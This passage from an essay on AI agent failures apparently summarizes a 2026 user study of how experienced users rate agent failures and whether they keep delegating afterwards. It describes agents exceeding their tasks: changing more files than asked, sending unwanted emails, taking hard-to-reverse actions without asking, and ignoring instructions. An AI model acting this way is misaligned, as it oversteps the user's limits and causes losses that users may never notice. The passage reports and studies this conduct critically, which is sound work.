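No one has measured these quantities for real users. It is plausible that the losses exceed what undo saves for agents that send messages, spend money or change live customer data, but doubtful for agents that mostly edit files.

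### What people do after a failure

If people delegate less after a loss, they could suffer fewer losses later. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) studied how failures relate to later delegation. The researchers used Reddit posts to identify 23 ways agents depart from what users expect, then showed 73 experienced users short scenarios based on real reports. Each participant rated five types of failure, saying for each whether they had experienced it themselves, how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate again.

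Of the 365 ratings, 187 came from participants who had experienced the failure. They rated it 0.60 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than participants who had not experienced it but found it plausible. They were also 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues compare this to a known pattern in research on risky choices, where people give a risk more weight when they read about it than when they learn about it from experience.

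The study does not show that failures make people delegate more. The researchers did not follow anyone from before a failure to after it, and they recruited people who delegate to agents frequently, so someone who gave up on agents after losing a customer database would not have been included. Participants may also have experienced milder failures than those in the scenarios.

One participant's account does involve undo. After an agent changed more than it should have, P034 used Git to inspect the changes, discarded them all and made the intended fix by hand. P034 called the failure slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again, which is understandable when an error only means repeating some work. But P034 also began setting explicit limits on the agent's tasks and reviewing every change before committing it, instead of trusting the agent's summary.

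Other participants' precautions would help less with external effects. Among people who had experienced a failure, the most common long-term response was to change the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of their proposed measures. People who were only imagining the failure were more likely to propose restricting the agent's permissions. Instructions protect less than restricted permissions because an agent can disregard them.

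Users also can't learn from failures they never notice. Participants expected the more serious failures to be harder to detect, including an agent taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking. The shop owner may therefore learn more from experience about errors in her own files than about emails that should never have been sent.
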